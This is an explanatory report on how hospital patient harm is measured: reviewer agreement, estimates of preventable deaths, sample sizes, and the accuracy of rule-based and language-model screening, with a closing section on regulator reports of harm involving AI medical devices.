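Review A found an adverse event in 15% of the records and review B in 18%, so chance alone would have produced 73% agreement. Actual agreement was 17 percentage points higher, out of a possible 27. For negligence, agreement was only 2 points higher than chance would have produced, out of a possible gain of less than 9.

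The problem is clearer if we ignore the records that both teams cleared. Both teams found an adverse event in 35 of the 69 records where at least one team did, about half. Both found negligence in only 4 of the 25 records where at least one team did, so when one team found negligence, the other usually did not.

The two teams' totals (48 and 56 adverse events, 13 and 16 cases of negligence) were much closer than their verdicts on individual cases. Brennan and colleagues took this as a sign that their overall rates were accurate despite the disagreements, which is reasonable if the disagreements were random. But the same researchers had trained both teams, and the comparison would not reveal errors that both teams made.

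### Do trigger tool teams agree?

In a Swedish test, five experienced teams from different hospitals used the Global Trigger Tool on the same 50 admissions (Schildmeijer and colleagues, 2012, *Assessment of adverse events in medical care*). Together they found 42 different adverse events, 29 of which were each found by only one team. The harm rate was 27.2 events per 1,000 hospital days according to one team and 99.7 according to another. Any two teams agreed on 88% to 96% of the verdicts, because both usually found nothing. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.26 to 0.77.

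The gap between the highest and lowest rates shows how much difference the choice of reviewers can make. It is about as large as the fall that Missouri Baptist, an American hospital, reported between 2004 and 2005. This doesn't disprove the hospital's improvement, because it kept the same review team.

Fifty records is a small sample. In *Assessing Inter-rater Agreement Across Five Teams Applying the Global Trigger Tool* (2026), Tvete, Deilkås and Neef had five Norwegian teams read the same 200 records. In 57.5% of the records, all five teams agreed on whether any adverse event had occurred. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.48. Five teams are less likely to all agree than two are. Kappa and a second published score, which corrects for chance differently, together imply that an average pair of teams agreed on about 79% of the records. Some teams found harm significantly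 more often than others. Tvete and colleagues think teams need better training and calibration before Norway can use their results in a national quality indicator.

Teams agree better with their own earlier reviews than with other teams. For *An evaluation of the Global trigger Tool method* (2025), eight Norwegian teams re-reviewed 958 records in 2023, having first reviewed them between 2016 and 2018. They reached the same verdict on 85% of the records (kappa 0.67), but were less consistent about the number and severity of events.

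This supports Griffin and Resar's advice to use the tool for tracking one hospital over time and not for comparing hospitals. But the verdict changed for about one record in seven. If equal numbers changed from "harm" to "no harm" and from "no harm" to "harm", the hospital's rate would stay the same. If most changed in one direction, the hospital would see a trend caused by its reviewers. Neither the 85% nor the kappa shows which of these happened.

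### Harm that nobody wrote down, and harm that care did not cause

Reviewers can agree perfectly and still be wrong, because they all depend on the same record. Leape (2000), one of the Harvard investigators, argues in *Institute of Medicine Medical Error Figures Are Not Exaggerated* that record review therefore gives a lower bound on harm. He points out that staff conceal some errors and never recognize others, and he cites autopsy studies that found potentially fatal misdiagnoses in 20% to 40% of cases. American hospitals now perform few autopsies. If a patient treated for pneumonia died of a blood clot in the lung, the record may describe a death from pneumonia despite proper treatment, and the reviewers would have no reason to doubt it.

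Other errors inflate the count, including hindsight bias, the tendency to blame an action once we know that things ended badly. Suppose a doctor sends home a patient with a headache. If the patient recovers, a reviewer will probably see a sensible decision, but if the patient has a brain hemorrhage that night, the reviewer may see a missed warning in the same notes. The Harvard reviewers found negligence more than twice as often in deaths as in injuries that healed within a month. Worse care may cause worse injuries, but reviewers may also have judged the same care more harshly when they knew the patient had died. We can't tell which from this study because its reviewers always knew the outcome. Leape accepts that hindsight bias would tend to raise the number of deaths attributed to care.

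Reviewers may also blame care for harm that the disease caused. Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016), in *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, describe a patient in intensive care whose organs are failing because of sepsis. Doctors give him an antibiotic despite his known allergy to it, he gets a rash, and they change the drug. A week later he dies of organ failure. The allergic reaction was a preventable adverse event, but it probably didn't cause his death.

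The same difficulty affects statistics on large groups. In one analysis cited by Shojania and Dixon-Woods, patients who caught the bowel infection *Clostridium difficile* already had an 8.0% risk of death, compared with 1.8% for those who never caught it. A researcher who compared only death rates would blame the infection for deaths caused by the patients' other illnesses.

Leape thought the errors in the two directions might cancel out, though he said nobody knew. Whether they do depends partly on how common the harm is. Suppose reviewers recognize 80% of true cases and wrongly accept 5% of the others:

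| | Patients with harm | Preventable deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Records reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 300 | 20 |
| True cases that reviewers recognize | 240 | 16 |
| False cases that they accept | 35 | 49 |
| Total they report | 275 | 65 |

When harm is common, the reviewers slightly undercount it. When harm is rare, equally good reviewers report more than three times the true number, because they have many more chances to find harm where there was none than to miss a real case. Preventable deaths are rare, so estimates of them are much more sensitive to reviewer error than estimates of harm in general.

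### How many deaths could better care have prevented?

The Institute of Medicine's range of 44,000 to 98,000 deaths a year was criticized within months. In the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, McDonald, Weiner and Hui (2000) objected that the Harvard team had not estimated how many of the patients would have died anyway. Their baseline was the death rate among all patients whose records had screened positive, whom they called the high-severity group. They counted 1,069 deaths in the sample, which is about 13.8% of the 7,743 records that physicians read. Since 13.6% of adverse events led to death, this comparison suggests that adverse events caused no extra deaths.

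In the same issue, Leape points out a serious flaw in the comparison. Death was itself one of the 18 screening criteria, so the comparison group included patients because they had died. If death had been the only criterion, the group's death rate would have been 100%. The group was also not especially ill. A patient could qualify because of an earlier hospital stay, while one who recovered smoothly from a major heart attack might not. The death rate across all 30,121 reviewed records is about 3.5%, but that is too low a baseline because it includes healthy newborns. Leape concedes that the study's data can't provide the right baseline.

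Leape's own evidence is weaker than his criticism. He reread the descriptions of the negligent deaths and concluded that the error was a major factor in 86% of them, and that in the other 14% it made the difference between survival and death for someone already severely ill. One patient bled from an unrecognized ruptured spleen, and another had signs of a blocked intestine that went untreated for more than 24 hours. But these were unpublished judgments by an investigator defending his own study. Leape also writes that the study excluded terminally ill patients, although Brennan and colleagues give a comatose patient with advanced lung cancer as their example of a counted death.

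Hayward and Hofer (2001), in a study subtitled "preventability is in the eye of the reviewer", had physicians review 111 deaths at seven veterans' hospitals, some of them several times, and estimate how likely each patient would have been to survive with optimal care. The physicians estimated that 6% of the patients would have survived, but only 0.5% would have survived in good condition for three months.

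Leape (2001), in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really*, objects that the 6% figure represents only about seven of 111 patients, that only 29 deaths had more than two reviews, and that elderly veterans do not represent the country. He also suspects that by 2001 many physicians wanted to show that the well-known estimates were too high. These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but they also weaken his claim that the 6% supports the Harvard result, which he puts at 8%.

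The main disagreement is about how the estimate of deaths should be used. Leape considers it indefensible to discount an error because the patient had little time left, and says that safety work aims to protect the next patient. That is a good argument for investigating all such deaths, but it doesn't justify the Institute's comparison with motor vehicle accidents, where most victims would otherwise have lived for many years. Brennan and colleagues had warned in 1991 that the deaths in their study were not directly comparable with deaths from such accidents. About 700,000 people die in US hospitals each year, so 6% would be 42,000 deaths and 0.5% would be 3,500.

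Later estimates were much higher. *A new, evidence-based estimate of patient harms associated with hospital care* (James, 2013) updated the Institute's figure to between 210,000 and more than 400,000 deaths a year, based on four studies that mainly used the Global Trigger Tool. Makary and Daniel (2016) put the number at 251,454 and called medical error the third leading cause of death in the United States.

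Shojania and Dixon-Woods show that these totals rest on little evidence. Makary and Daniel took a simple average of four earlier estimates. The record reviews that they and James relied on were designed to measure harm, not deaths, and each found 14 or fewer deaths linked to adverse events. One review found 14 deaths among 2,341 admissions, a count with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 23. Scaled up to the 33.6 million admissions that the Institute used, that interval becomes about 110,000 to 340,000 deaths. This range reflects only chance, not uncertainty about whether care caused the deaths. The scaling also applies the risks of adult medical and surgical patients to everyone in hospital, including the roughly one in ten admitted to give birth.

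Studies in which reviewers start with deaths and judge whether each was preventable usually give lower numbers. According to Shojania and Dixon-Woods, most put the share of preventable deaths between 1% and 3%, and the largest found that 3.6% of deaths had at least an even chance of being avoidable. At that rate, there would be about 25,000 such deaths a year in the United States. An older study by Dubois and Brook, which Leape cites, found a much higher share among patients who died of a heart attack, pneumonia or stroke.

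Reviewers also disagree widely about whether individual deaths were preventable. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, four physicians rated each death from 0 to 100 for preventability. The reliability of a single reviewer's ratings was 0.14, where 1 would mean that ratings differed only because the cases did. Four in five ratings were zero and 2.6% were above 50, but a statistical model placed 8.4% of the deaths in a "possibly preventable" group.

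| Source | What reviewers or researchers counted | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Dubois and Brook | Preventable deaths from three common conditions | 14% to 27% |
| *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths* | Deaths in a "possibly preventable" group | 8.4% |
| Hayward and Hofer | Would have survived with optimal care | 6% |
| Largest study cited by Shojania and Dixon-Woods | At least a 50% chance of being avoidable | 3.6% |
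| Hayward and Hofer | Would have survived in good condition for three months | 0.5% |

For Makary and Daniel's total to be right, better care would have to prevent more than a third of all hospital deaths, a larger share than even the top row gives. A figure in the low tens of thousands fits the direct reviews best, but it could be too low because reviewers can't see the diagnoses that everyone missed. Shojania has estimated that about 5% of US hospital deaths involve a missed diagnosis that might have changed the outcome if it had been made. Adding that 5% to the other totals would count some deaths twice, because a missed diagnosis and other errors can contribute to the same death.

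### Why the rate rose from 3.7% to 33.2%

The share of patients with an adverse event was 3.7% in New York in 1984 and 33.2% in 2004 in the three hospitals Classen and colleagues studied. The most recent large American study, *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates, Levine and colleagues, 2023), found at least one adverse event in 23.6% of admissions in Massachusetts in 2018. The study, known as SafeCare, covered a random sample of 2,809 admissions to three large and eight smaller hospitals. Nurses searched the records using triggers, and physicians then confirmed and graded the events.

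| SafeCare result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse events | 978 | |
| Preventable events | 222 | 22.7% of events |
| Events graded serious or worse | 316 | 32.3% of events |
| Admissions with a preventable event | 191 | 6.8% of admissions |
| Admissions with a preventable event graded serious or worse | 29 | 1.0% of admissions |

We can use the severity grades to see how much of the increase since 1984 comes from counting milder harm. SafeCare counted 35 events per 100 admissions, of which 11 were serious, meaning that the harm led to substantial intervention or a prolonged recovery. That threshold is closer to the Harvard definition. In Classen and colleagues' study, the trigger tool found 45 events per 100 admissions, or 19 if we exclude temporary harm that did not lengthen the stay.

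So a stricter definition removes more than half of the events in both studies, but the remaining rates are still three to five times the Harvard rate. This difference doesn't show that hospitals became that much more dangerous. The grades only roughly match the Harvard definition, and hospitals now use different drugs and procedures. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, notes that ways of capturing harm have improved since 1984. No modern team has reread the New York records, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

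Estimates of preventability vary just as much. The SafeCare physicians judged 23% of adverse events preventable, while HHS OIG's physicians judged 43% of harm events preventable among Medicare patients in the same year. The Medicare patients were older and came from all over the country, but differences between the physicians may explain the gap as much as differences between the patients do, because reviewers often disagree about what better care could have prevented.

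The SafeCare study also shows why a review of this kind can't settle the argument about deaths. The researchers found seven deaths and judged one preventable. One preventable death in 2,809 admissions would scale up to about 12,000 in 33.6 million, but because the estimate rests on a single case, the confidence interval runs from about 300 to 67,000.

### How many records does it take to see an improvement?

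Even perfect reviewers would face the problem of small samples. Suppose a hospital truly harms 30% of its patients and reviews 20 records a month, as Griffin and Resar recommend. The 95% margin of error for one month is:

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 20) ≈ 0.20, or 20 percentage points

A hospital that reviews 20 records a month could find harm in 10% of them one month and 50% in another without any change in care. Pooling a year's 240 records narrows the margin of error to about 6 percentage points.

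Comparing two periods is harder, because both rates are uncertain. If a safety program cuts the true rate from 30% to 25%, the number of records needed in each period is about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.30 − 0.25)² ≈ 1,250

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the hospital an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. At 20 records a month, the hospital would need more than five years to collect 1,250 records before the program and as long again afterward. A hospital that halved its rate to 15% would need only about 120 records in each period, which would take six months to collect. A single hospital can therefore use the Global Trigger Tool to detect a dramatic change, but most safety programs produce modest ones.

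### Has harm fallen?

To get around this problem, *Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care* (Landrigan and colleagues, 2010) pooled records from ten hospitals in North Carolina and applied the Global Trigger Tool to 2,341 admissions between 2002 and 2007. The reviewers read the records in random order so that, if they became stricter or more lenient as they went along, this would not look like a change in harm over the years.

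Reviewers from the hospitals' own staff found 25.1 harms per 100 admissions and no significant trend. The rate fell by an estimated 1% per year (confidence interval from a 6% fall to a 4% rise). Over the five years from the study's first year to its last, that range amounts to anything from a fall of about 27% to a rise of about 22%. The results are therefore compatible with a fairly large improvement, although people often cite the study as evidence that patient safety did not improve. Outside reviewers found that preventable harm fell by 8% a year, or about a third over five years, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.06).

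The national figures for Medicare patients are similarly uncertain. HHS OIG found harm in 27% of patients in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018. With fewer than 800 patients in each sample, the margin of error for the difference is more than 4 points, so the true rate could have fallen by up to about 6 points or risen by up to about 2.

Norway and Sweden have largely solved the sampling problem by running the Global Trigger Tool as national programs. Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues list a study of the two countries that covered 142,004 records from about 80 hospitals over six years. That is nearly 24,000 records a year, enough to reduce the margin of error for a 30% rate to about 0.6 points. But a large sample doesn't correct for reviewers changing their standards. If teams gradually stopped counting harm in one record in 50, the national rate would fall by 2 points, more than three times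 the margin of error. The two countries also reviewed records slightly differently, so the difference between their rates may not reflect how safe their hospitals are.

Changes in record keeping can have the same effect. In the Netherlands, the adverse event rate rose from 4.1% in 2004 to 6.2% in 2008, while the rate of preventable events did not change. *Trends in adverse events over time* (Shojania and Thomas, 2013) suggests that interest in patient safety may have led staff to document more harm. A hospital that teaches its staff to write down complications could look more dangerous for that reason alone.

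Shojania and Thomas think that general record review is too blunt to show whether a particular safety program works, because it lumps together many kinds of harm. Infections made up about 12% of the SafeCare events. If a hospital with the same mix of harm halved its infections, its total would fall by only 6%. If the share of patients harmed fell in proportion, from 30% to 28.2%, the hospital would need about 10,000 records from before the drop and another 10,000 from after it to detect the change.

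They recommend counting the specific harm that a program is meant to prevent. For example, 103 intensive care units that adopted a set of precautions for central lines reported that bloodstream infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days. A count like this doesn't require judgments of preventability or a random sample of all patients. But the study doesn't prove that the precautions caused the fall, because it had no control group, and in a later trial the units without the program improved as much as those with it. Infection counts also depend on how often doctors order blood cultures, so a unit can lower its rate by testing less.

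Shojania and Thomas would keep occasional general reviews, because new treatments and staffing patterns create new kinds of harm that a hospital would miss if it counted only known problems. They would even consider it progress if the overall rate of harm were the same in ten years but the kinds of events had changed.

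## Can software do the reviewing?

Griffin and Resar's allowances for the Global Trigger Tool come to about 39 minutes of staff time per record. At that pace, a hospital would need about 1,600 hours to review the 2,500 records it takes to detect a fall in harm from 30% to 25%. A hospital with 14,000 admissions a year would need more than 9,000 hours to review them all, or about five people working full time. So most hospitals that use the tool read small samples, and they do it at least a month after the patients have left. Classen, Li and Miller point out that retrospective methods can't give staff feedback in time to prevent harm (*An electronic health record–based real-time analytics program for patient safety surveillance*, 2018).

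### One overdose, three kinds of software

The man with the new knee received naloxone after two doses of morphine left him hard to wake. Three kinds of software could find his injury, each using a different part of his record.

**Rules on structured data** check fields with a fixed format, such as laboratory values, drug doses and diagnosis codes. AHRQ's *Triggers and Trigger Tools* uses naloxone on an inpatient ward as its example. Such a rule could flag the man's record within minutes of the naloxone dose, but the flag doesn't show whether morphine caused the problem. In five studies covered by *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records*, the share of naloxone flags that proved to be adverse events ranged from 20% to 91%.

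**Text search** looks for words and patterns in the notes. It could find "oversedated" in the doctor's note the next morning, but it would miss "difficult to rouse" unless a programmer had added that phrase. It also needs exceptions, as in a Norwegian search for patient falls that included "slipped in the bathroom" but ignored "the catheter fell out". The notes are worth searching because, according to *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a substantial amount of drug safety information appears only there.

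**Language models** take the notes and instructions like those for a human reviewer, and produce a verdict with reasons. A model could connect the midnight dose, the slow breathing at 1 a.m. and the quick recovery, and conclude that morphine caused temporary harm. It could also mistake a standing order for naloxone "if needed" for proof that the patient received it. *Utilizing large language models for detecting hospital-acquired conditions* (Cheligeer, Southern and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mistake, in which models treated a blood thinner given to prevent clots as evidence of a clot. Katz and colleagues (2026) identify deciding which drug caused which injury as the bottleneck in extracting drug injuries from notes.

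### Automated versions of the Global Trigger Tool

The Norwegian search was part of a larger test, reported in *Is a modified Global Trigger Tool method using automatic trigger identification valid*. Mevik, Hansen and colleagues used rules and text search to look for 42 triggers in 1,233 records from 2013. One physician then read the 658 records the software flagged. Mevik and colleagues compared the results with an ordinary Global Trigger Tool review of the same records.

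| | Software and one physician | Ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse events | 214 | 216 |
| Adverse events per 1,000 patient-days | 34.7 | 35.0 |
| Records with an adverse event | 189 | 186 |
| Hours of review | 23 | 411 |

The rates are almost identical, but only 110 records appear in both sets of results. Measured against the ordinary review, the automated method had a sensitivity of 59% and a positive predictive value of 58%. The kappa between the two methods was 0.51, close to the 0.48 that Tvete and colleagues found among five Norwegian teams who all used the manual method, so a second manual team might have disagreed with the first about as often as the software did.

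The time saving is less certain than it looks. The 23 hours are recorded time, but the 411 hours are exactly 20 minutes for each of the 1,233 records, so they seem to be calculated from the tool's time limit rather than measured. They also leave out the time of the second nurse and the physician.

O'Leary, Devisetty and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of traditional trigger tool to data warehouse based screening*, got a similar result with 250 medical patients. A traditional trigger tool found harm in 54 patients, and a set of 51 automated queries found it in 53. But both methods found only 46 of the 137 adverse events that at least one of them found, and only 2 of the 11 preventable ones. O'Leary and colleagues recommend combining the methods. Either method alone might be enough for a hospital that only wants a rate, but would miss many of the injured patients.

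Rules can also run while patients are still in hospital. Sammer, Miller and Jones (2017), in *Developing and evaluating an automated all-cause harm trigger system*, describe such a system, which the Adventist Health System piloted at two US hospitals. Nurses checked the records of current patients the software had flagged. According to Mathias (2017), in *Automated harm trigger system IDs patients at risk*, this process found 2,696 harms in 11 months, compared with 132 from manual review. This 20-fold difference doesn't measure accuracy, because software can screen every patient, while manual review normally covers a sample. Also, almost a third of the harms had begun outside the hospital.

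### Searching for missed diagnoses

Dhamanti and colleagues reviewed searches for delayed cancer follow-up. The searches had a sensitivity of 69% for possible colorectal cancer and 89% for possible liver cancer, and they narrowed hundreds of thousands of US veterans to about 1,200 people.

Broader triggers leave reviewers with many more records to read. Griffey, Schneider and colleagues screened 452,719 emergency records in *Multicenter Trial of the Emergency Department Trigger Tool for Adverse Event Detection* and found at least one trigger in 187,345. Reading all of those at five minutes each would take about 15,600 hours.

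Language models might reduce the number of records that people have to review. In *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers*, Marks, Gibney and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 288 emergency cases from nine Massachusetts hospitals in one health system. Some patients had gone home and then needed admission within 72 hours, and others had moved from an ordinary ward to intensive care within 24 hours. Two physicians read each case, settled their disagreements, and found a missed opportunity for diagnosis in 39 cases. The table shows results for three of the models.

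| Model | Found among 21 returning patients | Positive predictive value | Found among 18 intensive care patients | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 19% | 10 | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 17% | 6 | 55% |
| GPT-5 mini | 9 | 24% | 1 | 33% |

GPT-5 mini agreed with individual physicians more than any other model did, and almost as much as the physicians agreed with each other. But it found only one of the 18 missed diagnoses among the intensive care patients. Most cases contained no missed diagnosis, so a model that rarely reports one will usually agree with the physicians. Claude Sonnet 4 found the most missed diagnoses and agreed with the physicians least.

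Marks and colleagues estimate that a model could have cut a physician's reading time from 24 hours to about 12 while keeping at least 80% of the missed diagnoses. But they picked the best model and cut-off for each group using the same cases they used to estimate the saving, so it would probably be smaller on new cases.

### Language models looking for one kind of harm

Other recent studies gave models a narrower task. Cheligeer and colleagues looked for blood clots in the lung caused by hospital care. Six nurses had reviewed the records of 10,066 patients in Calgary and found 40 cases. The researchers then ran four small open models on selected passages from the same patients' notes. The abstract reports a sensitivity of 87.5% to 100%, but in the full results, two set-ups of one model found only about half the cases.

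Billing codes had a much lower sensitivity (15%), although more of their flags were correct (38%). This comparison is uncertain because the published figures for the codes are more consistent with 62 true cases than with 40.

In *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini look for surgical infections in 5,299 cases at Stanford. It flagged all 146 infections that specialists had found, along with 1,576 cases without one. It often mistook harmless fluid for an infection or flagged patients whose operation was for an existing infection. Finding all 146 infections is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 97.5%. The specialists had reviewed only cases preselected by other software, so the test could not count infections which that software had missed.

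The table shows these results beside the earlier ones. The figures for O'Leary and colleagues were calculated as if the traditional trigger tool were correct. None of the five studies tested its method in a separate hospital system.

| Source | Target | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mevik and colleagues | All adverse events | Ordinary Global Trigger Tool review | 59% | 58% |
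| O'Leary and colleagues | All adverse events | Traditional trigger tool | 53% | 47% |
| Cheligeer and colleagues | Lung clots caused by care | Nurses' record review | 50% to 100% | 7% to 17% |
| Miranti and colleagues | Surgical infections | Specialists' review of preselected cases | 100% | 8% |
| Marks and colleagues | Missed diagnoses | Two physicians, with disagreements settled | 6% to 86% | 17% to 55% |

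Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In *Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication*, GPT-4 reviewed 25,000 patient profiles in 92 hours for about $900 at February 2024 prices, or less than four cents each. The task was to identify rheumatoid arthritis rather than harm, and the profiles were short. A typical Calgary record ran to 17,000 words and would have cost roughly a dollar to review at the same prices.

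### Why most flags are false when harm is rare

The low positive predictive values in Calgary and at Stanford are mostly a result of how rare the harm was. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients (2%) have the injury, as in the earlier example, but the software's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. It flags 116 patients, of whom only 18 (about 16%) have the injury.

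| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 90% | 16% |
| 2% | 100% | 90% | 17% |
| 2% | 90% | 99% | 65% |
| 30% | 90% | 90% | 79% |
| 0.4% | 90% | 90% | 3% |

Nearly all the flags come from records without an injury, so raising the software's specificity greatly increases the share of flags that are correct, while finding every injury barely changes it. The same software would also appear to perform very well if it searched for any adverse event, since about 30% of patients may have one.

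The review *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* cites a comparison in which a model had a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 94%, but only 15% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply that about 1% of the hospital visits involved the side effects the model was meant to detect.

Software with a low positive predictive value can still be useful as a screen. In the 2% example, a reviewer would read 116 records instead of 1,000 and still find 18 of the 20 injuries. But nobody should treat the flags as a count of injured patients.

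Software can also perform worse when it moves to another hospital. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* tested this with an easier question, whether a patient had recently lived in a long-term care facility. The same instructions gave a positive predictive value of 78% at one hospital system and 40% at another. Fewer patients at the second had lived in such a facility, but that alone would have lowered the figure only to about 70%. A fall in specificity from 98% to 93% caused most of the drop. Revising the instructions raised the positive predictive value to 52%.

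### Does a person have to confirm each event?

Marks and colleagues, Miranti and colleagues, and Cheligeer and colleagues all want people to check what the models flag. IHI says that AI should enhance human judgment, not replace it, and notes that little real-world evidence exists on using AI to review safety events. At current levels of accuracy, the case for checking is strong if a hospital will act on an individual verdict, for instance by telling a patient that care injured them.

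But a person who checks the software's flags will still confirm some false ones. In the 2% example, if a reviewer with the same 90% sensitivity and specificity read the 116 flagged records, and made mistakes independently of the software, the reviewer would confirm about 16 true injuries and 10 false ones. If the reviewer tends to be misled by the same notes as the software, the reviewer will confirm more of the false flags. Human reviewers also need checking. In a study of dental records that Dhamanti and colleagues describe, an expert panel rejected a third of the 490 adverse events that the first reviewers had identified.

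Reviewers may also defer to the software's answer. *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework for Identification of Cutaneous Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2026) compared reviewers working with and without a model to find skin reactions to cancer drugs. With the model, they took about half as long, and their F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, rose from 0.77 to 0.88. Agreement between reviewers, measured by kappa, rose from 0.50 to 0.82. The better F1 score suggests that the model helped, but some of the extra agreement could come from two reviewers accepting the same suggestion.

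Reviewers who check only the flagged records also can't find the injuries the software missed. In the 2% example, two injuries remain among 884 unflagged records, so a reviewer would have to read about 440 of them to find one.

A hospital that only wants a rate may not need to confirm every event. It could have people review random samples of flagged and unflagged records and use the results to correct the total. Vanderbilt Health's *AI finds drug safety signals in clinical notes* (2026) makes a similar distinction between uses. The researchers say their model, which looks for side effects of cancer immunotherapy, isn't accurate enough to support clinical decisions but could be valuable for collecting cases across many hospitals.

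### Harm that is missing from the record

Like human reviewers, language models can't find an injury that left no trace in the notes. In the Calgary study, gaps in the notes also affected the scoring. Some patients received treatment for a suspected clot that no documented test confirmed. The nurses counted these patients as negative, so a model that flagged one of them counted as wrong, even if the patient had a clot.

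Other gaps arise because the software can't read all the relevant information. Mevik and colleagues had to leave out nine triggers, including antidotes and vitamin K, because staff wrote that information by hand and scanned the pages. Their rules would have missed the man's naloxone dose. The Stanford model had no access to laboratory results or scans. Better connections between systems could close these gaps.

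Software might find documented harm that people miss. At 250 words a minute, a person would need over an hour to read a typical Calgary record, while Global Trigger Tool reviewers stop after 20 minutes. But the Calgary models didn't process whole records either. A keyword filter cut the typical record to about 6,900 words, and a stricter filter cut it to about 200.

### When better detection looks like worse care

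Better software can raise a hospital's measured harm rate even when care is improving, just as better reporting can raise its number of incident reports. If the true rate falls from 30 to 27 adverse events per 100 admissions while the sensitivity of the review rises from 60% to 80%, the measured rate, assuming no false positives, rises from 18 to about 22.

A software update can also make harm appear to fall. Given the same instructions and the same intensive care cases from Marks and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 38 patients and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 15. A hospital that switched models and counted flags would have reported a 60% fall in missed diagnoses.

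If a hospital knows how accurate its software is, it can correct for false flags and missed injuries:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the 2% example, this gives (0.116 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1), or 2%. When harm is rare, a small error in the specificity can change the corrected estimate a lot. If the specificity falls to 89% and the hospital still uses 90%, the estimate rises to 3.2%, and the hospital would think that harm had increased by more than half.

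A safer approach is to run the old and new versions on the same records and have people check a sample of each version's results. A hospital can also keep one version unchanged and rerun it on records from earlier years, which is an advantage over human reviewers. This would keep changes in the reviewer's standards from affecting the trend, but not changes in what staff write down.

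## What do voluntary reports reveal about harm involving AI?

Reports to regulators and safety organizations show that AI products have contributed to some injuries, but such reports are few, and many describe ordinary equipment faults. They can't show how often AI harms patients, because nobody knows how many injuries go unreported and the reports don't include how often people used each product.

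### Reports to the US device regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a national database of reports on medical devices. Federal rules require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals also have reporting duties, while individual clinicians and patients can choose whether to report. Most of these reports are therefore mandatory, but manufacturers often depend on users to notice problems and tell them.

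An early analysis covered 266 reports, filed between 2015 and October 2021, on devices that used machine learning. Manufacturers had filed 241 of them, and only 14 were voluntary. The analysis's best-known result, cited in *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026), is that 43 of the reports (16%) described actual harm. More than half of those 43 involved extra exposure to X-rays, often because staff had to repeat a failed scan. One mammography device accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, mainly because of mechanical faults. Only 25 reports mainly concerned wrong results from an algorithm.

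Mistakes in using the devices were reported less often than problems with the devices themselves but were more likely to involve harm. Ten of the 18 reports about mistakes in use involved harm, compared with 33 of the 248 about device problems. In five cases, people having a heart attack checked themselves with a home heart monitor that showed a normal rhythm. The monitor could detect certain irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, and at least one of the five delayed seeking care because of the result. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which covered 903 devices, found that use-related problems were also the most common trigger for recalls.

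The 266 reports are now mostly of historical interest, since they all date from before the release of ChatGPT. Later analyses include newer devices but often can't establish whether AI contributed to the event. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 429 reports on AI-enabled devices. AI may have contributed to 108 of the events (25%), and another 148 reports (35%) contained too little information to judge. The share of events to which AI may have contributed could therefore be from 25% to 60%.

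*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of them. It also reports that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but the four most-reported categories of device in its own breakdown add up to only 82%.

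Many of the 943 reports are also incomplete or misleading. The location of the event is missing from every one, and the date is missing from 32%, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. Two reports are classified as deaths, but in both cases the family member who called the manufacturer did not link the death to the device.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts reports on a different set of 691 devices. The FDA had received 489 reports, which concerned only 36 of the devices. Of these reports, 458 were of malfunctions, 30 were of injuries and one was of a death. The other 655 devices may be very safe or rarely used, or their users may not recognize failures.

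### Pennsylvania's search for AI

Pennsylvania requires hospitals to report events that did no harm as well as those that did. Kepner and Jones (2026), in *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*, counted 326,672 reports for 2025 from hospitals and other facilities, of which only 4% were classified as serious. The database now holds more than 5.3 million reports, which makes it a promising place to look for rare problems.

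Taylor (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, searched the database for events involving AI. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), the state agency that runs the database, also published the results in its newsletter. The results come from a "limited sample" of unstated size, so they can't be used to estimate even a rough rate.

In most of the sampled reports, AI had helped to detect or prevent a problem. For example, it found something important on a scan that a person had missed, or warned staff that a patient was about to get out of bed, though they couldn't get there before the patient fell. Taylor found very few reports that described AI as a cause. In some of these, AI had misread an image. In others, a new AI program for a monitoring device sent staff so many notifications that they were reportedly slow to spot an urgent finding.

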